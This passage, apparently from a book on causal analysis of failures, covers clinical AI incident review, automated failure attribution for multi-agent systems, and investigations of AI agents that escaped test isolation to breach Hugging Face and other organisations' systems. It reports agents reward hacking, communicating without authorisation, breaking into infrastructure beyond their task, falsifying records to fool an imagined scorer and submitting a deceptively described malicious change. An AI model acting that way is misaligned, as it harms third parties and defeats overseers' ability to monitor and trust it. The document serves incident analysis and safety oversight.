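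Amazon argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* replied that a person could have made the error but didn't. The reply is sound as far as it goes, just as Suzy's rock caused the bottle to break even though Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If Kiro made the change, both its action and the excessive permissions caused the outage. Amazon has a good reason to start with the permissions, since tighter ones would stop both people and tools. It also made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that the missing review was another weakness.

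### Reviewing failures in clinical use

A system can fail even when every part appears to work. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to a mistake.

Hospitals face the same difficulty when clinicians use AI. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (September 2026), Mui, Sittig and colleagues proposed a review modelled on the meetings at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications. Reviewers trace the risk from the patient's data through the model's output, the interface, the clinician's interpretation and the action taken, to whoever noticed the problem. They classify each case by its trigger (what exposed the weakness), mechanism (how the system produced the risk), clinical pathway (how it affected care) and corrective action (what the hospital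 will change). Each corrective action gets an owner and a deadline.

Frontline staff record the prompt, the output, what a safe answer would have been and what they did. Investigators add the model version, settings and logs if they can get them. If a supplier cannot provide the logs, or nobody knows which version was running, the reviewers record that as a separate weakness. This rule is useful because missing records would otherwise make a case look simpler than it was.

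In one example, a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks for more methotrexate. Her records give the dose but not how often she takes it, and her pill bottle says daily. Methotrexate is usually taken weekly for this condition, and daily doses can be fatal, so the safe response would be to flag daily dosing as a dangerous error and verify the schedule before refilling. The model recommends a refill for daily use. Its instructions had already told it to point out missing information that affected a recommendation, so another reminder would be a weak remedy, as reminders were in the hospital studies. The reviewers instead proposed a fixed software check of dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review.

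Two reviewers classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Both had helped write the proposal, and the cases were illustrations in which no clinician acted on the advice. In all five, the mechanism was a bad recommendation from the model, so the exercise didn't test whether reviewers can agree when the interface misled a doctor or rushed ward staff skipped a check, which are the cases the method was designed to handle. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried the method prospectively, and they want future studies to measure whether preventable failures recur.

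## Tracing an AI agent's failure to a step or a condition

The methotrexate reviewers had one question and one answer to examine. An AI agent, meaning a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, leaves a much longer record. Several agents often share a task, and one agent's mistake may not show until another has acted on it many steps later. Finding the mistake by hand is slow. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid experts to label failed runs that averaged 33 steps, and each run took an expert about 31 minutes.

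Researchers have therefore tried automated failure attribution, in which a language model reads the record of a failed run and identifies the agent and the step responsible. They call that step the *decisive error*.

### The decisive error

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) defines a decisive error in the usual way, as one whose correction would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one.

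In symbols, let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τₜ be the same run with step t corrected and everything after it carried on from there. The steps whose correction would rescue the run form the set

D = {t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0},

and the decisive error is t* = min D, the earliest member. The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

D applies the but-for test to each step, and taking the minimum selects a single step as the cause. Unlike the Ariane Board, these researchers state their rule for choosing, and the rule is useful. Guo and colleagues describe a run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. A later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. Correcting the final answer would also have made the run succeed, but a developer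 needs to know about the misreading.

The definition works badly when a run contains two unrelated errors and either alone would have made the answer wrong. If only one is corrected, the run still fails because of the other, so neither belongs to D. The decisive error is then a later step at which an agent could still have caught both errors. If there is no such step, the run has no decisive error.

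### A run that either of two corrections would rescue

In this invented example, a company with six spare laptops asks a team of agents to order enough for its new staff.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for a laptop for everyone starting this year |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens last year's list and reports 18 starters. This year's list has 31 |
| 3 | Buyer | Subtracts the 6 spare laptops and drafts an order for 12 |
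| 4 | Checker | Should recalculate the order from this year's list, but approves it without opening the list |
| 5 | Buyer | Orders 12 laptops. The company needed 25 |

If the researcher had opened the right list, the buyer would have ordered 25. If the checker had recalculated, it would have sent the order back. The buyer had no reason to doubt the figure, so D contains only steps 2 and 4. The decisive error is step 2, and the responsible agent is the researcher.

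A developer who sees only that label will work on how the researcher chooses files. Suppose that in 1,000 such orders the researcher opens the wrong list 40 times and the buyer gets the subtraction wrong another 60 times. The checker skips its check half the time and otherwise catches every error. The company then gets 50 wrong orders, and the labels look like this:

| Agent | Wrong orders labelled as its fault | Wrong orders prevented by repairing it |
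|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 20 | 20 |
| Buyer | 30 | 30 |
| Checker | 0 | 50 |

The checker never appears in the labels because a check comes after the error it should catch, but repairing the checker would prevent every wrong order. The skipped check plays the same role in these failures as the missing hardware protection did in the Therac-25 overdoses.

A different rule would give the same run a different label. *AgentRx* (2026) labels each of 170 failed runs by the first critical failure from which the run could not recover. In the laptop run that is probably step 4, because the checker could have rescued the order until then. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead traces a failure to its origin, the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure, which may come before the decisive error.

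### Scores on Who&When

Most of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. Experts labelled each run with one agent and one step. Some runs come from teams of agents assembled by a program called CaptainAgent, and these average 9 steps. The others come from Magentic-One, a team designed by people, and average 29 steps. A random guess would find the right step about one time in 9 for the CaptainAgent runs and one time in 29 for the Magentic-One runs.

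The benchmark paper compares three ways of using a language model as the judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole record and names a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels as the error. In binary search, it picks the half of the record that contains the error, then divides that half again until one step is left. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

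Scores for the step have risen a great deal since then. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, ran the three original methods and their own on all 184 runs with newer models. These are the results with the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% |
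| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% |

DeFA first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps. It then picks out suspicious steps and traces their effects. For each one, it checks whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether the run would then have succeeded. The all-at-once judge often picks a step adjacent to the labelled one, so some of its errors may come from miscounting steps rather than misdiagnosing the failure.

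*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models with simple prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short runs, identifying the step responsible for the failure in 52.4% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long runs, with 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 beat the newer Opus 5 by a single run on the long set.

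The best judges therefore disagree with the label about half the time. How many of those disagreements are the judges' mistakes depends on how accurate the labels are.

### Whether experts agree

In and colleagues asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of the right strategy. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept an attempt to write code.

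These figures resemble the poor agreement over links in the AcciMap experiment. But they don't measure how often experts would disagree about the decisive error, because an expert could mark a minor mistake that the others had noticed and thought harmless.

In and colleagues ranked the steps in each run by how many experts had marked them, then scored models by how closely their rankings matched, with 1 being a perfect match. On the long runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. On the short runs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. The researchers concluded that models had done badly on earlier benchmarks because of the single label, not a lack of ability. The single label is a plausible cause, but a lack of ability may be one too, because a ranking is an easier target that earns credit for partial overlap, and 0.44 is still far from perfect.

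Other researchers have loosened the single label in different ways:

- *RecordRoute* (2026) works with labels that can list several acceptable agents and steps. A judge can still get full credit for naming one, so this allows for ambiguity more than for joint causes.
- *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives each of 263 failures a primary label, for the earliest mistake that the evidence supports, and secondary labels for problems with checking and repair. In the laptop run, a secondary label would record the skipped check.
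- *POIROT* (2026) marks each of seven components, including hardware and a person, as involved in the failure or not. That gives 2⁷ = 128 possible answers, and several components can share a failure.

### Replaying the run

A label based on reading the record is only a prediction that correcting the step would have prevented the failure. Researchers can test the prediction by correcting the step and running the agents again from there, much as xAI replayed posts to Grok after deleting its instructions. *AgenTracer* uses such replays to label failed runs and also creates failures by injecting errors.

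*Who&When Pro* produces failures only by injecting errors. It replayed the first part of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the run continue, which yielded 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the errors that turned success into failure. The evidence for each label is therefore strong, because the same run succeeded without the error.

The method also selects the failures that suit a single label. A run enters the collection only if one error was enough to spoil it, so the collection leaves out errors that do harm only in combination. *VERSE* (2026) shows that these could matter. Its experiments injected 3,868 single faults into 297 successful runs, and 35.7% of the faults caused a failure. Two faults at once caused a failure 81.0% of the time. If each of the two had a 35.7% chance of causing a failure independently, the figure would be

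1 − (0.643 × 0.643) ≈ 59%.

The difference suggests that some faults are worse together, though the pairs may also have included more of the harmful kinds.

Injected errors can be easier to find, too. With GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% of 300 runs from Who&When Pro, compared with 52.7% on Who&When. Even the all-at-once method scored 69.7% on Who&When Pro, up from 17.9% on Who&When. Cleaner labels may explain some of the increase, but some injected errors may also be recognizable without the rest of the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that was given each step alone. In runs from ALFAgent, a text-game agent in Who&When Pro, the classifier found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, found it 58.8% of the time.

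The injected errors left clues to their location. In ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, because the steps after the injection contained no reasoning. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, those judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Scores for judges without such training fell by at most 9 points, so the audit gives more reason to doubt trained judges than methods like DeFA that prompt an existing model.

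It also affects a claim by Zheng and colleagues that models encode the faulty step internally but fail to identify it in their answers. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models as they processed the Who&When runs. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the model's own answers did so in at most 14.3%. But unlike the prompted model, the classifier was trained on labelled runs, so it may have learned patterns in the labels as well as information encoded in the model. In the audit, a similar classifier on another benchmark was correct on 77.8% of injected failures and only 30.9% of natural ones.

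Replaying a deployed agent's run also has practical limits. An engineer can rerun the laptop agents only if somebody saved a copy of the company's files as they were that day. As with any language model, one good result proves little, so the engineer would have to compare many corrected reruns with many uncorrected ones. Rerunning the purchase at step 5 would require a simulated shop.

### Conditions that are not steps

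Some causes of a failure are conditions rather than steps, so using a better judge or replaying single steps won't identify them. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) drew on aviation's methods for studying human error and sorted the causes of agent incidents into three categories. *System factors* are choices developers made in building the agent. *Contextual factors* are the conditions in which the agent was working. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly.

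| Category | What it covers | Laptop run | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools and users) | The scaffolding accepted an approval without evidence of a check | The instructions and code in use that day |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | Last year's list was still in the folder | The files and tool results that the agents received |
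| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decisions, actions | The researcher took the old list for the current one, and the checker accepted its figure | The log of each step, with the agent's written reasoning |

Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the incident and treat them as results of the other two kinds of factor. The decisive error in the laptop run is a cognitive error, so their analysis would go on to look for its causes, which the label does not identify. They also argue that different people could act on different categories of factor. The company could delete the old list today, while the developer could make the scaffolding reject any approval without a recalculated figure.

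Investigators need records to test the hypotheses the framework produces. Ezell and colleagues ask developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases seldom include an agent's reasoning or browser history, because reports are voluntary and the material is sensitive. Zheng and colleagues cite a benchmark called TraceElephant as evidence that judges with complete records can be substantially more accurate.

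An agent's written reasoning can still mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research on reward hacking, in which a model scores highly on a task by means its designers did not intend. Models penalised for reasoning about reward hacking could learn to hide it. An investigator should therefore compare the agent's reasoning with its actions.

The cause of a failure may also lie outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to rule out the test and its environment before they blame an agent, since a check that crashes can make correct work look like a failure. It recommends leaving the attribution unresolved and naming the missing observation if the record does not isolate one origin. Benchmarks that require one step per run do not allow an unresolved attribution.

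### Failure types and drafted fault trees

Developers who want to know what usually goes wrong can sort whole runs by type of failure. The best-known scheme for teams of agents is MAST, by Cemri and colleagues. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes it as 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 runs, and reports that poor coordination and system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. MAST also covers verification failures, so it can record a checker's failure to catch a mistake, which attribution to a single decisive error leaves out.

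The scheme describes a run as a whole, so it does not tell a developer which step to look at. Its list of types is also incomplete. *AssetOpsBench* (2025) applied 14 failure modes, apparently the same ones, to 881 runs by agents that help to maintain industrial equipment. System design was the most common source of failure. The paper also allowed up to two new types for each run, and found 122 cases in which agents overstated what they had completed and 160 in which they recovered badly from errors. Allowing new types will probably produce some, but a false claim of completion is a serious fault that a developer would want to count.

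Judges vary in how well they recognise types of failure. In Deng and colleagues' tests on Who&When Pro, the best method matched the labelled type in 41.0% of runs, about half as often as it found the step. *VERSE*, however, reports that a judge reading a record identifies the type of failure far more reliably than its location. The two used different lists of types, which may explain the conflict. People have similar trouble with broader schemes for classifying AI incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently, and think it useful for a database to offer several schemes at once.

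A fault tree shows how conditions combined to cause a failure, which a type or step label leaves out. For the laptop orders, the tree is V and (R or B), where V is the skipped check, R is the wrong list and B is the buyer's arithmetic. A language model can draft such a tree from a written incident report much faster than an engineer can.

The draft can only be as good as the report. The AND gate is correct only if the skipped check would have caught the error, and a report that mentions the wrong list and the skipped check may not establish that. A model can fill the gap with a plausible guess, which looks the same in the draft as a tested gate. The model is also likely to leave out whatever the report leaves out, such as the old list in the folder. An engineer with the logs can test the gate at V by restoring the check and replaying the order, which is not possible from a news story alone.

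## The investigations of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

Research on failure attribution mostly deals with one team of agents working on one task. In July 2026, OpenAI had to explain a failure that involved about 1,200 agents, most of them working on separate tasks. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software through a specified weakness, and had tried to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Some escaped the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

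Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was involved. Four days later, OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### OpenAI's two accounts

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary. It attributed the breach to a combination of its models, which were running with reduced refusals so that the test would show their full abilities. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. This gives the models' goal but doesn't explain why they went so far to reach it. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions only one model, although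 the article reported the combination.

In August OpenAI published a technical report that attributed the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The report named impossible tasks in the benchmark, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. Its security chapter instead listed unexpected coordination between agents, unknown vulnerabilities in supporting software, and indirect network paths. Only the communication between agents is on both lists. Each list suits its chapter, since researchers can change a model's persistence through training and engineers can close a network path. Elsewhere the report discussed reward hacking, the safeguards missing from internal tests, and staff's failure to escalate early signs.

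The August report is much fuller than the July statement, which mentioned cheating and the missing safeguards but not the impossible tasks, the messages or the early signs. But the report's use of the word "rare" is doubtful. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and the report describes an unsolvable training task on 8 May and agents leaving each other notes within days of it.

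These conditions also tend to occur together, like the stale documents and missing reviews in the chatbot example. An agent with an impossible task searches longer for a way around it, so it is more likely to find other agents' notes.

### The evidence for each factor

| Factor | OpenAI's main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Cheating rose over the training runs behind the research model | Trend found in hindsight |
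| Persistence on apparently impossible tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were ones no model had solved | Correlation |
| Unauthorised communication | Serious cases rose sharply during one training run | Trend found in hindsight |
| Goals adopted from other agents | The agents' messages and reasoning | Reading of records |
| Safeguards absent from internal tests | The tested tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in a production setup | Test, partly preliminary |
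| Early signs not escalated | Alerts and an outage before the breach | Records of events, judged in hindsight |

OpenAI looked for reward hacking in the written reasoning from past training and test runs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. That example shows how training could have taught the model to cheat. The upward trend in cheating is weaker evidence, because a model that becomes more capable during training may cheat more simply because it can. OpenAI could separate these explanations by training a version without the faulty rewards, but it reported no such experiment. Its reviewers knew what they were looking for, which helped them find more cases but could have led them to count borderline ones. OpenAI acknowledged that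 a clever shortcut is sometimes what a developer wants.

The evidence on impossible tasks is more striking. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, but unsolved tasks differ from the others in more than one way. Some may be merely very hard, and agents work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the board. The direct test would be to remove the unsolved tasks and run the agents again, and OpenAI did not report one.

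OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. The company set those budgets itself, so this comparison is closer to an experiment, although the report doesn't explain how OpenAI assigned them.

OpenAI found in its review that the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly flat during one training run while the serious cases increased. OpenAI believes the habit of sending these messages grew out of training in which agents could collaborate through an official tool. According to the report, the research agents had also trained while an unintended message board and internet access were available, so an environment that OpenAI had not secured may also have contributed to the habit.

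The missing safeguards have the best evidence of any factor, because OpenAI changed the conditions and measured the result. After the breach, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that this tendency can drop more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's production scaffolding and instructions. Later in the report, it credited a similar drop to the setup for Codex, its coding tool, and called those experiments preliminary. The wording "can drop" does not give a typical result. Because the scaffolding and instructions were changed together, the test also does not show which one mattered.

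OpenAI also did not name the model it tested. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, so the result may come from a different model than the one that did most of the damage. A 100-fold drop might not have prevented the attack. If it had applied equally to the roughly 700 agents that joined, about seven would still have taken part. One agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others, though fewer agents on the board would also have made fewer discoveries for others to follow.

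OpenAI deliberately left out the safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Their absence was normal for this kind of test, much as classification errors were normal for Uber's developmental car, so the danger depended on the other protections.

### The warnings before the breach

In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating through an internal service. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents launched on or after that day carried out the breach.

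OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not been aware of the message board or its significance at the time. It accepted that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have led to an earlier response. This defence is fair for the May observation but weaker for July, when responders already had direct evidence that agents had taken over an internal system.

The restart supports the firmest but-for claim of all the conditions OpenAI described, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running if the evaluations had stayed off. Yet the "confluence of events" leaves out the decision to restart and includes only features of the test and the models. Senator Josh Hawley focused instead on OpenAI's conduct, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He opened an inquiry and called it "reckless" that the company had not taken more drastic action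 once its researchers knew what the agents were doing.

OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and those who answered the June alert let the run continue. OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, a rule that may prove more valuable than the extra monitoring.

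### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is an outside report on the breach by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

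The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection was likely to make attackers look more typical than they were. On the last visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by whether an agent had used the main message board. In all, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

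Wijk and colleagues disagreed with OpenAI about the motive and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their answers would be scored. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of setting up the main board, so they had little need to steal them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues understood, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

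If that is right, the breach also depended on a mistaken belief, and a different remedy is needed, because hiding the answer keys would do little to stop an agent that is looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's August report, however, described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each:

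| Motive detected | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting its target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick a main motive for each agent, it named the scorer for about 60% of them, and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

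The same figures only weakly support OpenAI's claim that messages drew models away from their goals, because most of the agents already had their own reason to join and the classifier detected an assignment in only a quarter of them. Agents that gave up their own chance of success are better evidence. Some agreed to risky experiments because the results might help the others, even though they would probably fail their own tasks as a result. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. One of those that agreed was reluctant until another agent pressed it to honour its commitment.

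Influence from other agents did not always determine whether an agent joined the attack. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined anyway, but one decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out.

### Records and analysts that may be unreliable

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, which showed output that the recorded action would not have produced. The agents wanted to be able to deceive the scorer they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues saw no attempt to deceive human readers. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation it had observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, but OpenAI's report does not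 explain the difference.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and most were too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one case, an agent under investigation had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive.

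Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying about the evidence, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had. Using a model from another developer would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records. The findings the investigators traced through individual messages are more reliable than the percentages.

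OpenAI could also redact anything in the report that was not public. The investigators had secured in advance the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they pointed out. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets and removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They wrote that this concern had affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

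### How scope limited the causes

The investigation's seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

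The investigators could therefore find that impossible tasks had contributed, because they had been asked about the benchmark. They could not assess whether faulty rewards had taught the model to cheat, or whether managers should have kept the tests switched off after 5 July. In Ezell and colleagues' terms for agent incidents, the scope covered contextual factors and cognitive errors but left out most system factors. A reader who took the report as a full list of causes would conclude that the benchmark mattered and that training and management did not, even though nobody had asked the investigators about training or management. In the Swedish hospital case, three bodies with different mandates found much the same causes, but here the mandate excluded some possible causes from the start.

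The data also covered a limited period. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. The official period was longer, from 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, so the criticism is fair in substance. The evidence from May and June, which matters most for identifying early signs and understanding how the behaviour developed, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

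Outside these investigations, Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released its logs, and pointed out security errors by the company and in the third-party software it relied on. Those errors help explain how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, as do the weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, without which the agents could not have broken in. However, these security failures have little to do with why the agents attempted the attack.

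METR had already proposed a broader kind of inquiry in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the most serious ones. These researchers would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned repairs would address its source. To answer, they would need to:

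- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts and interview staff
- search the training data for similar behaviour
- ideally, remove parts of the training data to measure their influence

Wijk and colleagues had the interviews and most of the transcripts, but they could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible way to contain the danger, but it prevented anyone from testing what the model would have done under other conditions. OpenAI kept copies in restricted storage, so a later investigation could still run them under tighter isolation.

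The last item on METR's list would provide the strongest evidence and cost the most, because it requires retraining the model. A test of GPT-4o's reward signals would have required the same. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first. The six-day inquiry, which fits that description, established much of what the agents did and thought, but the explanation of the behaviour's origin still rests on OpenAI's own review.

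### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, found the three incidents in six of them, and blamed misconfigured test environments run by third parties. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

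The connection is a strong but-for cause, because without it the models could not have reached anybody's real systems. It is also the explanation that spread most easily. An entry in a public incident monitor, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), stated that a malfunction due to misconfiguration had directly caused the unauthorised access. An AI system wrote at least part of that entry.

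The models' conduct also mattered. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that one of them realised partway through that it had entered a cloud account unrelated to its exercise and stopped. A faulty connection therefore did not make every attack continue to the end. This shows that a model in such a test could notice the mistake and act on it, although it is not a controlled comparison because the models faced different exercises.

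In September Anthropic published an assessment of how its models had behaved. It still described the misconfiguration, but according to SecurityWeek the company was now most concerned about the reckless behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a post on noze's company blog, argued that the assessment contradicts the July explanation. But the assessment does not contradict what Anthropic said in July about the misconfiguration. Anthropic kept that cause and gave more weight to another, much as OpenAI had done between July and August.

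Both causes need fixing because each fix covers cases that the other would miss. A correctly isolated test protects outsiders even from a reckless model, until the isolation fails, as it did at OpenAI. A model that stops when it detects signs of a real system also limits the harm from connections that nobody has noticed. This works only if the model acts on those signs even after its developer has told it that nothing around it is real, so accurate instructions would help too.

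The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. The July review missed this incident because it did not cover a separate batch of affected transcripts. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic found the batch in August while compiling material for METR, so preparing for an outside investigation had already improved the record.

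Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators broader access than OpenAI's did. They can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with them. The additional transcripts matter most for judging the models' conduct, because METR can see how the same models behaved in correctly configured tests. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

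## How causal findings become standards and reporting rules

OpenAI changed how its staff respond to alerts after the Hugging Face breach, but other developers do not have to act on its findings. They would have to only if somebody turned a causal statement into a recommendation and a regulator or legislature made that recommendation a requirement. A standards committee may supply the technical details, and engineers need a test that shows whether a product complies. People reword the finding at each step, and their wording determines what the rule covers.

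The NTSB's findings on the 2025 Washington collision are partway to becoming a standard. According to WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026), the Board has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The jet in the collision did not have it. A Senate bill, the ROTOR Act, would require it. Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026) reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators the crash "wouldn't have occurred" if the bill had been law.

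The Senate passed the bill unanimously, but it fell one vote short in the House in February 2026. The leaders of two House committees had drafted a broader bill, the ALERT Act, which they said addressed all 50 of the Board's recommendations. Their draft required the FAA to write a rule mandating the best locator technology, but did not itself require ADS-B In. The NTSB published a comparison of the draft with its recommendations and refused to support the draft. The two sides were still at a standoff in July, according to *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026).

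The disputed equipment relates to the limits of the alerting systems, which the Board had ranked only as a contributing factor. The helicopter route came first in the probable cause, but the FAA had already dealt with it. A condition's rank in the causal statement therefore doesn't determine whether lawmakers take it up. Having a specific recommendation that fits easily into a bill may matter more.

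### The Comet and its windows

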